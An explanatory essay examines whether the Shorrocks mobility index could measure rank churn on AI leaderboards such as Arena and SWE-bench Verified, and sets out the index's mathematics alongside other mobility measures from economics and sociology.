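# The Shorrocks mobility index and AI leaderboards: what changes in model rankings say about benchmarks

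## What a leaderboard ranks, and why its order changes

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their score on a test or by people's votes. Developers quote these tables when they launch a model, and companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out. The order changes often, sometimes within days. Economists and sociologists have long studied similar changes in other rankings, such as households ranked by income. One of their standard tools is the Shorrocks index, which equals 0 when nobody changes class, such as an income bracket, and 1 when the starting class does not help predict the final one. No published study appears to have computed it for an AI leaderboard. Whether it would help people interpret a leaderboard depends on what the leaderboard ranks and why its order changes.

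### Scores and ranks

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Moritz Hardt describes the original method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The method was to split the data in two, let developers do what they liked with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. Developers of language models now train on much of the internet and no longer share a training set, but every model still attempts the same tasks.

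SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, is a typical case. A model either solves a task or fails it, and its score is the share it solves:

$$\hat{\tau}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ solves task $i$ and 0 if it does not. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) took a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which listed 173 models. The two tied leaders had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2 percent. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher. Some leaderboards first average scores over several subjects or benchmarks, then rank models the same way.

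The other main kind of leaderboard has no fixed tasks. At Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reports more than 240,000 votes. Arena ranks models by their Bradley-Terry ratings, which its *FAQ* compares to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model's rating is a number, and the difference between two models' numbers predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. Arena fits these numbers to all the votes at once. If models A and B have ratings $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)})$, so equal ratings mean even odds. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, explained that it finds the ratings by logistic regression and that it used to call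 the result an Elo score.

On a fixed test scored by a plain average, a model's score does not depend on which other models take the test. A rating from votes is relative to the other models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) argue in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that this changes what developers have reason to invest in, because a model's rank then depends on what its competitors can do. Results on fixed tests can be relative too. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the strong models at the top. This can happen when a benchmark combines the models' relative standing on each task, but not when it takes a plain average of their scores.

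Turning any score into a rank loses the size of the gaps between models. The table below shows five consecutive entries from a 2025 example leaderboard in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the release of its ranking code.

| Model | Rating | Lead over the next model, in points | Lead in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 1074.80 | 0.32 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 1074.48 | 3.20 | 1 |
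| Grok 3 (preview) | 1071.28 | 4.07 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1067.21 | 5.95 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.26 | – | – |

In the table, leads of 0.32 and 5.95 points each count as one place. On the conventional Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, these leads mean winning only about 50.05 and 50.9 percent of votes. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) discuss a similar problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. With enough questions, a statistical test can separate mid-ranked models whose accuracy differs too little to matter. They suggest setting a margin in advance, for instance two percentage points, and treating models within it as equivalent. Ordinary ranks have no such margin, so any mobility measure built on them also treats negligible differences in score as differences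 in place.

### Why the order changes

Churn here means any change in rank between two editions of a leaderboard, whatever its cause. True movement means only a change in the order of the models' underlying quality on the tasks the benchmark represents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a dated public record of the site's changes, shows how much else can change the rankings.

On 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026, Arena added at least one model to at least one of its leaderboards. A new model that ranks above an older one pushes it down a place, even though the older model hasn't changed and nobody has measured it again. According to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), new models took third, sixth and seventh place on the text leaderboard in a single month, and Grok 4.1 and Opus 4.5 fell out of the top ten. Whether this is true movement depends on whether one is ranking models or developers.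 The models that were there all along may have kept the same order, while one developer may really have overtaken another. Removing a model moves everything below it up. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site can retire a model that is no longer public or that has a newer successor in the same series. Additions and removals both complicate a mobility index, which needs the same members at both dates.

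A name can also stay on the leaderboard while the model behind it changes. Developers run most commercial models on their own servers and can replace one without renaming it. The software developer Willison (2025) called the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" risky to build on for this reason. Sometimes only the way a leaderboard accesses a model changes. In August 2026, Arena restated the scores of two image models after it began to reach them through their native endpoints instead of an outside host. A replacement model may well be better or worse than its predecessor, in which case the change in rank reflects a real difference, but a reader who sees only the name and the rank cannot tell whether it does.

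Rankings also change because of measurement noise, the part of a score that would differ if someone measured the same model again with other tasks, votes, prompts or runs. Xu and colleagues stress that a benchmark score is a sample average over a small set of tasks, so a different set would have favoured somewhat different models. Gaps at the top are small enough for this to matter. In 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks in 500. The software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers adds variation too, because it involves many defensible choices of format and settings. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found that these choices gave each of 12 models a range of accuracies rather than a single value. On a leaderboard based on votes, the noise comes from who votes and what they ask. LMArena's uncertainty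 intervals for the five models in the table above all overlap. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the intervals allow.

The people who run a leaderboard also revise the test. Arena used to score how well an AI agent handles a computer's command line by counting the turns it took to recover after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. On 12 October 2026 the site began counting failures per command instead, and noted in its log that "many models have shifted". In May it had started to include votes from battles inserted into ordinary chat sessions, where requests are longer, harder and more often about code. Until November 2026 a model's score on the agent leaderboard could fall because the average of the field had changed. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of the site's announcements, records that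 Arena then anchored the scores to a set of established models. Fixed tests are revised or retired too. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra treats this as the most visible case of wider trouble with leaked test material and wrong answer keys. The index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks, had reached its fifth version when Lambert (2026) wrote *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*.

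Developers also have some influence over what the table shows. Arena lets them test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented undisclosed testing of this kind and selective reporting of the scores. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best one benefits from luck as well as quality. According to Willison, Meta climbed the leaderboard with a version of Llama 4, the "experimental" entry in the table above, that was not the one it released. Arena now requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Developers can also influence results on fixed tests. Reiter (2025) describes how OpenAI reported much higher SWE-bench Verified results for its model o1 than Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark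 himself. OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that Reiter thought was perhaps justifiable, but that made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### What "stable" can mean

If someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 75 kilograms each time, the scale is reliable. If that person weighs 70 kilograms, the scale is not valid. Stability describes the person's weight rather than the scale, and means that the weight will be the same next month. After a month of dieting, a good scale should give a different reading.

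On a leaderboard, reliability is how closely a repeated measurement of unchanged models matches the first. Stability is how much of the underlying order persists from one date to another. Validity is whether the score measures the ability people think it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows a similar definition of construct validity from psychological testing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that language model researchers often take a benchmark score at face value as performance on the task, whereas psychologists would first want several conditions met.

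*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, used three AI models as judges. They ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.955, where 1 would be perfect. Yet their average marks differed by a full point. *K-Bench* concludes that the ranking is reproducible when the judge changes, but that this doesn't establish whether the marks are at the right level, since judges who agree on the order can still all be wrong.

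### The question

Heavy churn can suggest that benchmarks measure nothing lasting, and a steady order can suggest that they do measure something lasting. There are serious arguments of both kinds. *There Is No Neutral Harness* argues from instability under equally defensible settings that a single leaderboard number is not a property of the model. Hardt argues from stability, using an earlier generation of image classifiers. Their accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, but their order largely did, even to a dataset of noisy web images that researchers had built to resemble the original as little as possible. He infers that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Most people follow leaderboards over time, however, and neither argument addresses change over time.

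Churn over time may reflect real changes in which models are better. If developers overtake one another every few months, a perfectly reliable and valid test would show a new order every few months, and a test that kept showing the old order would be wrong. So a high rate of churn counts against a benchmark only once someone has shown that the models' real order changed less than the leaderboard did.

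A steady order is no easier to interpret. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared a leaderboard of six models based on expert judgments with one based on crowd workers' judgments, and every model kept its place. But when the researchers resampled the test items and recomputed both leaderboards, at least one model changed place in 28 percent of cases. They attribute the original result partly to the leaderboard being short and having one large gap in scores. The order would have changed on a leaderboard of the length usually published in the field.

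A ranking can also stay the same because the test is too easy to satisfy. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) examined a benchmark for methods that predict which ready-made vision model will do best on a new dataset. One model, ResNet-152, came first on 8 of the 10 datasets. A method could therefore do well by returning the same ranking every time without looking at the data, and the paper treats this stable order as a defect of the benchmark.

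The Shorrocks index is calculated only from moves in the ranking, so it cannot by itself show what caused them. The same moves give the same value whether the models improved, the votes happened to fall differently, or Arena rewrote a formula.

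## How the Shorrocks index is built

A leaderboard shows which models lead today, but not whether the same developers led a year ago. *The Measurement of Mobility*, by the economist Anthony Shorrocks (1978), starts from a similar problem in economics. A measure of income inequality describes a single year, so it leaves out how many of the less affluent will move up later in life. Similarly, a few firms may hold most of a market in one year, but their power over it also depends on whether they continue to dominate it. Many indices of mobility already existed, mostly in sociology. Shorrocks objected that people had proposed them because each had some appealing interpretation, and had hardly discussed what properties such an index should have, so he began with those properties.

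### From two rankings to a matrix

The index summarises a transition matrix, a table of the moves between classes from one date to another. Carroll, Hoffman and Young (2026), in *Mobility*, build one for the wealth of US households. They rank the households at the first date and cut the ranking into equal groups, usually fifths. They do the same at the second date. Then they work out, for each starting group, what share of its households finished in each group. If $N_{ij}$ households started in class $i$ and finished in class $j$, and there are $n$ classes, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

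$$p_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{N_{i1}+N_{i2}+\dots+N_{in}}$$

Each row adds up to 1. The entries on the diagonal, $p_{11}, p_{22}, \dots, p_{nn}$, are the shares that finished in the class where they started.

The matrix below comes from the Cleveland Fed's *Income Inequality Matters, but Mobility Is Just as Important* (2016). It shows how the incomes of US households headed by a working-age man changed over ten years.

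| Fifth in 2003 | Poorest in 2013 | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Richest | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Of the households in the poorest fifth in 2003, 64 percent were there again in 2013, and 1 percent had reached the richest fifth.

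The choice of class boundaries affects what counts as a move. Formby, Smith and Zheng (2004), in *Mobility measurement, transition matrices and statistical inference*, contrast fixed boundaries, such as a set number of dollars, with boundaries that put equal numbers in each class. With fixed boundaries, general economic growth counts as mobility when it moves people into higher classes. With equal-sized classes, somebody can move up only if somebody else moves down, so the matrix records only changes in relative position. Classes based on a leaderboard's ranks would work in the second way, so the matrix would show no movement if every model improved but kept its rank.

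### Four conditions that conflict

Shorrocks defined a mobility index as a continuous function that gives each transition matrix $P$ a number $M(P)$. He then listed conditions that one might want it to meet. Four of them matter most here:

- Normalization: $0 \le M(P) \le 1$ for every transition matrix.
- Monotonicity: if some off-diagonal entries of $P$ are larger than those of $P'$, and none is smaller, then $M(P) > M(P')$. If more people leave their class, the index should rise.
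- Immobility: $M(I)=0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Everyone stays put.
- Perfect mobility: $M(P)=1$ if all the rows of $P$ are identical. The chance of finishing in a given class is then the same wherever a person started.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but no index can meet the first, second and fourth together. Two classes are enough to prove it. Take these matrices:

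$$H=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Under $H$, half of each class moves to the other. The rows of $H$ are identical, so perfect mobility requires $M(H)=1$. Under $S$, everyone changes class. The off-diagonal entries are 1 in $S$ and ½ in $H$, so monotonicity requires $M(S)>M(H)=1$, but normalization limits $M$ to at most 1. Raising that limit would not remove the conflict, because perfect mobility is meant to have the maximum value and $M(S)$ would still have to exceed it.

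Shorrocks explained the conflict by distinguishing two meanings of mobility. One is movement, or how many people change class. The other is unpredictability, or how little a person's present class helps predict their future one. Both are zero when nobody moves. As more people move, their future class normally depends less on their present one, so the two rise together. But they diverge when the ranks reverse systematically, as under $S$. Everyone moves, but a person's starting class still determines their final class exactly, so in this sense $S$ is as rigid as $I$.

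Parker and Rougier (2001), in *Measuring Social Mobility as Unpredictability*, give the example of a table of occupations with separate classes for first-year and second-year apprentices. Nearly everyone in the first class moves to the second within a year. A measure of movement would therefore show high mobility, mostly because the table separates apprentices by year.

Shorrocks considered several ways to resolve the conflict. One was to weaken monotonicity, so that extra movement could leave the index unchanged but not lower it. A large class of matrices, including both $H$ and $S$, would then share the top value. Another was to give up the perfect mobility condition. With two classes, $S$ would then be the only matrix that could score 1. But $S$ can occur only if the two classes swap sizes exactly. If nine firms in ten are small at both dates, the small firms cannot all have become large.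 With three or more classes, it is also unclear which matrix should replace $S$, so the choice of index would determine what maximum mobility means. Shorrocks preferred to keep both conditions and exclude matrices that nobody is likely to observe.

### The formula

The index that he offered as an example is

$$M(P)=\frac{n-\operatorname{tr}P}{n-1}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}P$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. In the income table the diagonal adds up to 2.81, so $M=(5-2.81)/4$, or about 0.55.

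The formula is easier to interpret in another form. A member of class $i$ leaves it with probability $1-p_{ii}$. QuantEcon's *Measuring Mobility*, an online lecture, rewrites $M$ as the average of these probabilities divided by the average under perfect mobility:

$$M(P)=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_{ii})}{(n-1)/n}$$

In the income table, the average probability of leaving a class is 0.44. With five classes and perfect mobility, it would be 0.8, because one household in five would land in its old class by chance. So households left their class a little over half as often as they would have if their position in 2003 had made no difference.

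The index can also be expressed in terms of time. If a family leaves its class with probability $1-p_{ii}$ in each generation, it stays for $1/(1-p_{ii})$ generations on average. The economist S. J. Prais calculated these average stays in 1955 for fathers and sons in England. In his data, 38.8 percent of sons from the top administrative class remained in it, which gives an average stay of 1.63 generations. Apart from a scaling factor, $M$ is the reciprocal of the harmonic mean of these stays. Lubrano (2019) therefore calls $M$ the Prais index in *The Econometrics of Income and Social Mobility*.

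$M$ averages over classes, not people. In Prais's data the top administrative class held 3.7 percent of the fathers and the skilled manual class 43.2 percent, but the two count equally because each contributes one diagonal entry. Equal-sized classes avoid this problem, but $M$ still uses only the diagonal. As Carroll and colleagues note, its value is the same whether the poor become rich at once or only slightly less poor, as long as the same number leave their class. Other indices, such as Bartholomew's, count how many class boundaries people cross.

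Shorrocks also published a different family of mobility indices in 1978, which some writers call the Shorrocks index too. These indices don't use a transition matrix. *Mobility and Mobility Measures* (Cowell and Flachaire, 2025) gives their formula, which compares inequality in people's combined income over two periods with average inequality within each period. The formula needs income amounts as well as classes, and its result depends on the inequality measure chosen. In one of the paper's examples, three people exchange incomes, and the result is 0.74 with one inequality measure and 0.50 with another.

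### Why M can exceed 1

If the diagonal adds up to less than 1, $M$ is greater than 1. Its highest possible value is $n/(n-1)$, which occurs when nobody stays in their class. For the swap $S$, this is 2. In a three-class example from QuantEcon, everyone in the first class moves to the second, everyone in the second to the third, and everyone in the third to the first, so $M=1.5$. At $M=1$, people leave their classes as often as they would by chance. Mengesha, Brouw and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't*, mistakenly describe $M=1$ as the case in which no one remains in their initial state. With five classes, that case gives $M=1.25$.

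A value of exactly 1 can also mislead. Suppose there are three classes, where all members of the top class stay in it and the members of the other two classes swap places. The diagonal is 1, 0, 0, so $M=1$, even though every move is perfectly predictable.

Shorrocks excluded such cases with a condition on the matrix. In real data, the large entries cluster around the diagonal. The simplest way to express this would be to require $p_{ii}\ge p_{ij}$, so that staying is at least as likely as moving to any other particular class. But that is too strict. If 70 percent of people finish in class 1 wherever they start, members of class 2 are more likely to move there than to stay, and yet this is perfect mobility. He therefore allowed each class a weight. A matrix has a quasi-maximal diagonal if there are positive numbers $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ such that

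$$\mu_i\,p_{ii}\ge \mu_j\,p_{ij}\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

With the right weights, classes that attract many people no longer break the rule merely because they are large.

This is enough to keep $M$ at or below 1. Dividing both sides by $\mu_i\mu_j$ gives $p_{ii}/\mu_j\ge p_{ij}/\mu_i$. Now add up over all $j$. Since each row of the matrix sums to 1, the result is

$$p_{ii}\ \ge\ \frac{1/\mu_i}{\sum_{j}1/\mu_j}$$

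The right-hand sides for all the classes add up to 1, so the diagonal adds up to at least 1 and $M$ cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only when the rows are identical. For these matrices, $M$ therefore meets all four conditions, and $M=1$ means that the starting class gives no information about the final one.

Shorrocks found no exceptions in the examples from the works he cited, but he could only conjecture that all observed matrices have a quasi-maximal diagonal. A later table of British fathers' and sons' wealth, used by Parker and Rougier, does not. Shorrocks's appendix shows that a quasi-maximal diagonal implies $p_{ii}p_{jj}\ge p_{ij}p_{ji}$ for any two classes. In the table, 32 fathers fall into the second of five classes and 32 into the third. From the second class, 8 sons stayed and 7 moved to the third. From the third, 6 stayed and 9 moved to the second. Since 8 × 6 is less than 7 ×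 9, no set of weights can make the diagonal quasi-maximal. With so few families, the violation may be due to chance, but a leaderboard usually has few models per class too. The table's $M$ is 0.89, which does not reveal the violation.

### Different time spans

People have more opportunity to change class when the two dates are further apart. For US household wealth, QuantEcon computes $M=0.56$ from 1984 to 1989, 0.66 from 1984 to 1994 and 0.74 from 1984 to 2003. A fair comparison between two countries, or two leaderboards, therefore needs the same span for both. If the data cover different spans, one can try to convert one matrix to the other's span, but Shorrocks showed that which of the two appears more mobile may depend on which matrix is converted.

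In his example, one matrix covers a year and the other two years. Think of them as belonging to countries A and B, each with three classes. In B, 44 percent of every class are in the same class two years later, and 28 percent have moved to each of the other two. A's matrix, for one year, is less even:

$$A_{\text{1 year}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0.3&0.4&0.3\\0.3&0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ is 0.65 for A and 0.84 for B, but A's matrix covers one year and B's covers two. If A's first-year probabilities also apply in the second year, to everyone in a class regardless of their earlier history, the process is a Markov chain, and multiplying A's matrix by itself gives its two-year matrix. The diagonal of that matrix is 0.84, 0.28 and 0.25, so $M$ is 0.815, still slightly below B's. The two can also be compared over one year, using the one-year matrix that gives B's when multiplied by itself.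 That matrix has 0.6 along the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else, so $M$ is 0.60, and A is more mobile than B.

| Basis of comparison | M for A | M for B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.65 (one year) | 0.84 (two years) | B |
| Both over one year | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Both over two years | 0.815 | 0.84 | B |

A short calculation that Shorrocks does not include shows why the order reverses. Every transition matrix has $n$ eigenvalues, numbers that describe how fast the different parts of a starting pattern fade. One of them is always 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so $M$ equals 1 minus the average of the others. Over one year, the others are 0.6 and 0.1 for A, and 0.4 and 0.4 for B. A has the lower average, and so the higher $M$. Over two years each eigenvalue is squared, which gives 0.36 and 0.01 for A, and 0.16 and 0.16 for B. Now B has the lower average.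 Part of A's starting pattern fades almost at once, and the slower part makes up more of what remains over a longer span.

Shorrocks (1976), in *Income Mobility and the Markov Assumption*, had already given reason to doubt that one year simply repeats another. He studied 800 male employees of the same age, using their incomes in 1963, 1966 and 1970. He multiplied the matrix for the first three years by the matrix for the next four and compared the product with the actual matrix for all seven. The product implied that 57 percent of the lowest income class would be in that class in 1970, but 69 percent were. For the highest class, it implied 58 percent, but the actual figure was 72 percent. One explanation he considered was that a year's income includes a temporary part. A man who has an unusually good year tends to fall back afterwards, so his future income depends on more than his latest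 income. The US wealth data also show less mobility than repetition would produce. If the moves of 1984 to 1989 had simply repeated, $M$ would have reached 0.87 by 2003, but it was 0.74.

### Period consistency and the half-life index

An index would avoid reversals like the one between A and B if it satisfied what Shorrocks called period consistency:

$$M(P)\ge M(Q)\ \text{ implies }\ M(P^k)\ge M(Q^k)\quad\text{for all whole numbers } k\ge1$$

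Period consistency requires that if one matrix ranks at least as high as another over one period, it also does so over any number of periods. Parker and Rougier call this a very demanding property, and almost none of the indices in use had it. It also conflicts with monotonicity, again because of the swap $S$. Two swaps put everyone back where they started, so $S^2=I$. If $S$ ranked at least as high as some matrix $R$ with a little movement in it, period consistency would require $I$ to rank at least as high as $R^2$, although people move under $R^2$ and nobody moves under $I$. $S$ must therefore rank below every such $R$, however small the movement. Since the index is continuous, $S$ can then rank no higher than $I$, but monotonicity requires it to rank higher.

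Even a period-consistent index may give different values for different spans. Shorrocks therefore put the length of the period, $T$, into the index and asked for period invariance:

$$M(P;T)=M(P^k;kT)$$

If the process is a Markov chain, such an index has the same value whether the data are one year apart or five. One index that meets this requirement uses the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute size, $\lambda_2$. Suppose the shares of people in each class start away from their long-run values. After enough periods, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda_2|$ each time. The number of periods that it takes to halve is

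$$h=-\frac{\log 2}{\log|\lambda_2|}$$

and the half-life in years is $hT$. Shorrocks turned this into an index between 0 and 1 by setting $M_H(P;T)=e^{-hT}$. A short half-life gives a high value.

For country A, $\lambda_2$ is 0.6 over one year, which gives a half-life of 1.36 years and an index of 0.26. For B, the half-life is 0.76 years and the index is 0.47. The one-year and two-year matrices give the same values, so B is now more mobile on either basis. But the ranking depends on the choice of index. Shorrocks described another period-invariant index, $1-|\det P|^{\alpha/T}$, which uses the determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues. With $\alpha=1$, it is 0.94 for A and 0.84 for B on either basis, which reverses the ranking. A known weakness of this index is that the determinant is zero whenever two rows are identical, so the index then indicates perfect mobility even if the other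 rows are quite different.

Shorrocks acknowledged several drawbacks of the half-life index. It generally violates monotonicity, and he doubted that any acceptable restriction on the matrices would fix this. It can also be 0 even when people move. For example, if the top class is closed and everyone below it reshuffles at random, $\lambda_2$ is 1, the half-life is infinite and the index is 0. In 1978, computing the eigenvalues also required programs that not everyone had, though this is no longer an obstacle. Very little was known about how sampling error affects the index. He concluded that perhaps no single statistic has all the properties one would consider essential.

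Some of the inconsistencies come from treating time as separate steps. Zarkin, Geweke and Marshall (1986), in *Mobility Indices in Continuous Time Markov Chains*, extended the approach to people who can change class at any moment, and found that many of the inconsistencies do not arise. The swap $S$, for instance, cannot occur in such a model, because the model's transition matrices always have a positive determinant and the determinant of $S$ is −1.

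### What the index takes for granted

Shorrocks's $P$ contains the true probabilities of moving between classes. Users of the index must estimate them, usually from a sample. Formby and colleagues worked out how far the estimates are likely to be from the true values. With fixed class boundaries, the standard error of an entry $p_{ij}$ is $\sqrt{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})/m_i}$, where $m_i$ is the number of people who started in class $i$. For an entry of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 if 100 people started in the class and 0.16 if ten did.

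That calculation accounts for sampling error but, like everything in Shorrocks's 1978 paper, assumes that each household is placed in the right class at both dates. Surveying every household in the country would remove the sampling error, but some households would still report their incomes wrongly. A household that reports too little at the first date and the correct amount at the second can appear to climb a class, and $M$ counts this the same as a real rise in income.

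## Other measures of mobility in sociology and economics

M uses only the diagonal of a transition matrix, so it measures how often people leave their class on average. It does not show which classes people tend to stay in, or how far they go when they leave. It also cannot separate people who traded places from people who moved because the classes changed size. Sociologists and economists have developed other measures to capture these differences, including some that use ranks instead of classes.

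### Which classes people stay in

Prais's data on English fathers and sons came from a survey of 3,500 men. Lubrano reports that skilled manual families stayed in their class for 1.90 generations on average, and top administrative families for 1.63. The skilled manual class was by far the largest, so many sons would have ended up in it whatever their fathers did. Prais therefore compared each figure with what it would be under perfect mobility, which was 1.69 generations for skilled manual families and 1.02 for top administrative families. Skilled manual families stayed 12 percent longer than they would have under perfect mobility, and top administrative families stayed 59 percent longer.

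Many sociologists made a similar comparison using the counts in a mobility table. They divided the number of sons in their father's class by the number expected if a son's class were independent of his father's. Goodman (1969), in *On the Measurement of Social Mobility*, objected that this ratio can show persistence where there is none. The following table is one of his invented examples.

| Father's class | Son upper | Son middle | Son lower |
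|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 250 | 300 | 200 |
| Middle | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Lower | 100 | 300 | 200 |

If the first entry were 100 instead of 250, the three rows would have the same proportions and mobility would be perfect. The only sign of persistence is the extra 150 sons who stayed in the upper class. Yet the ratio of actual to expected sons is above 1 for every class: 1.55 for the upper class and 1.06 for the other two. The extra 150 sons raise the upper class's share of the totals and lower the other classes' shares. This reduces the numbers expected to stay in the middle and lower classes, which pushes the ratios for those classes above 1.

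Goodman's solution was to estimate the expected shares only from people who changed class. Let $R_j$ be the share of people who would finish in class $j$ if their origin made no difference, estimated in this way, and let $A_j$ be the share of those starting in class $j$ who actually stayed. His index of persistence is

$$G_j=\frac{A_j-R_j}{1-R_j}$$

In the example, $R_j$ is 1/6 for the upper class, 1/2 for the middle and 1/3 for the lower. The shares who stayed are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3, so the index is 0.2 for the upper class and 0 for the others. A positive value can be read as the proportion of "stayers", people certain to remain in their class. Everyone else is a "mover", whose chances of entering each class do not depend on origin, so a mover may still end up in the old class. Here 20 percent of the 750 sons of upper-class fathers are stayers, which equals the extra 150.

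A negative value means that fewer people stayed than if their origin had made no difference. Goodman found this for the middle class in both Britain and Denmark, with values of −0.22 and −0.21. The usual ratios, 1.16 and 1.29, would have suggested that middle-class sons were especially likely to stay. His method works only if the people who changed class fit the assumed pattern, as they closely did in these three-class tables. When he divided the British data into five classes, he also had to set aside some moves between neighbouring classes.

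Goodman did not relate his index to M, but the two have a simple connection. The shares $R_j$ add up to 1, so substituting $A_j=R_j+(1-R_j)G_j$ into the formula for M gives

$$M=1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-R_j)\,G_j$$

M is therefore 1 minus a weighted average of the persistence in each class. It avoids the distortion in the usual ratios, because the expected shares add up to 1 however people are distributed. But negative persistence in one class can cancel positive persistence in another. In Goodman's British table, sons left the middle class more often than chance would predict, but the overall M of 0.76 doesn't show this.

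### Structural and exchange mobility

Sociologists also distinguish structural mobility from exchange mobility. Structural mobility comes from changes in the mix of jobs. If an economy gains professional jobs and loses manual ones, some manual workers' children must move up, even if no professional's child moves down. Exchange mobility is people trading places, which Cowell and Flachaire call "pure movement of position".

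In Prais's data, about 65 percent of sons were in a different class from their father. The skilled manual class shrank from 43.2 percent of fathers to 40.9 percent of sons, and the semi-skilled class grew from 13.1 to 17.0 percent. The classes that grew gained 5.2 percentage points in total, so at least 5.2 percent of sons had to change class to produce the new sizes. On this count, about 5 of the 65 percentage points were structural mobility and the other 60 were exchange mobility. The split is approximate, partly because the fathers in such a survey aren't a sample of an earlier workforce, since men with several sons are more likely to be included and men without sons can't be.

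M counts both structural and exchange mobility. Using classes of equal size at both dates rules out structural mobility. On a leaderboard, the moves that new models cause among older ones resemble structural mobility.

### How far and how fast people move

Three matrices from QuantEcon show what M leaves out about moves between classes. For each matrix, the table below gives the percentage of each starting class (poor, middle or rich) that is in each class one period later.

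| Economy | Starting class | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Poor | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ladder | Middle | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Ladder | Rich | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Jumper | Poor | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Jumper | Middle | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Jumper | Rich | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sticky | Poor | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Sticky | Middle | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Sticky | Rich | 20 | 10 | 70 |

In the ladder economy, people can move only to a neighbouring class. In the jumper economy, they leave their class just as often, but the poor and the rich who leave mostly move straight to the opposite end. In the sticky economy, the poor and the rich leave less often, but those who do usually go to the opposite end.

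Bartholomew's index measures distance by counting the class boundaries that people cross. For classes of equal size, the version that equals 1 under perfect mobility is

$$B=\frac{3}{n^2-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

The second-eigenvalue index, $1-|\lambda_2|$, measures how quickly the effect of the starting class fades. It uses the same eigenvalue as Shorrocks's half-life index.

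Mean first passage time measures how long people wait to reach a particular class. If $T_{ij}$ is the average number of periods before someone in class $i$ first reaches class $j$, then

$$T_{ij}=1+\sum_{k\ne j}p_{ik}T_{kj}$$

The formula counts one period for the first move, plus the average remaining wait from the new position if that move does not reach $j$. For $i=j$, it gives the average time to return. The index is $n$ divided by the average of all the $T_{ij}$, so shorter waits give a higher value.

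| Index | Ladder | Jumper | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Bartholomew, normalized | 0.562 | 0.862 | 0.562 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mean first passage time | 0.643 | 0.631 | 0.549 |

M is the same for the ladder and the jumper because their diagonals are the same. Bartholomew's index gives those two different values, but it gives the ladder and the sticky economy the same value, because frequent short moves can count as much as rarer long ones. It also needs classes with a meaningful order, as Parker and Rougier note, whereas M stays the same if the classes are reordered. Leaderboard ranks have such an order, but many occupations do not.

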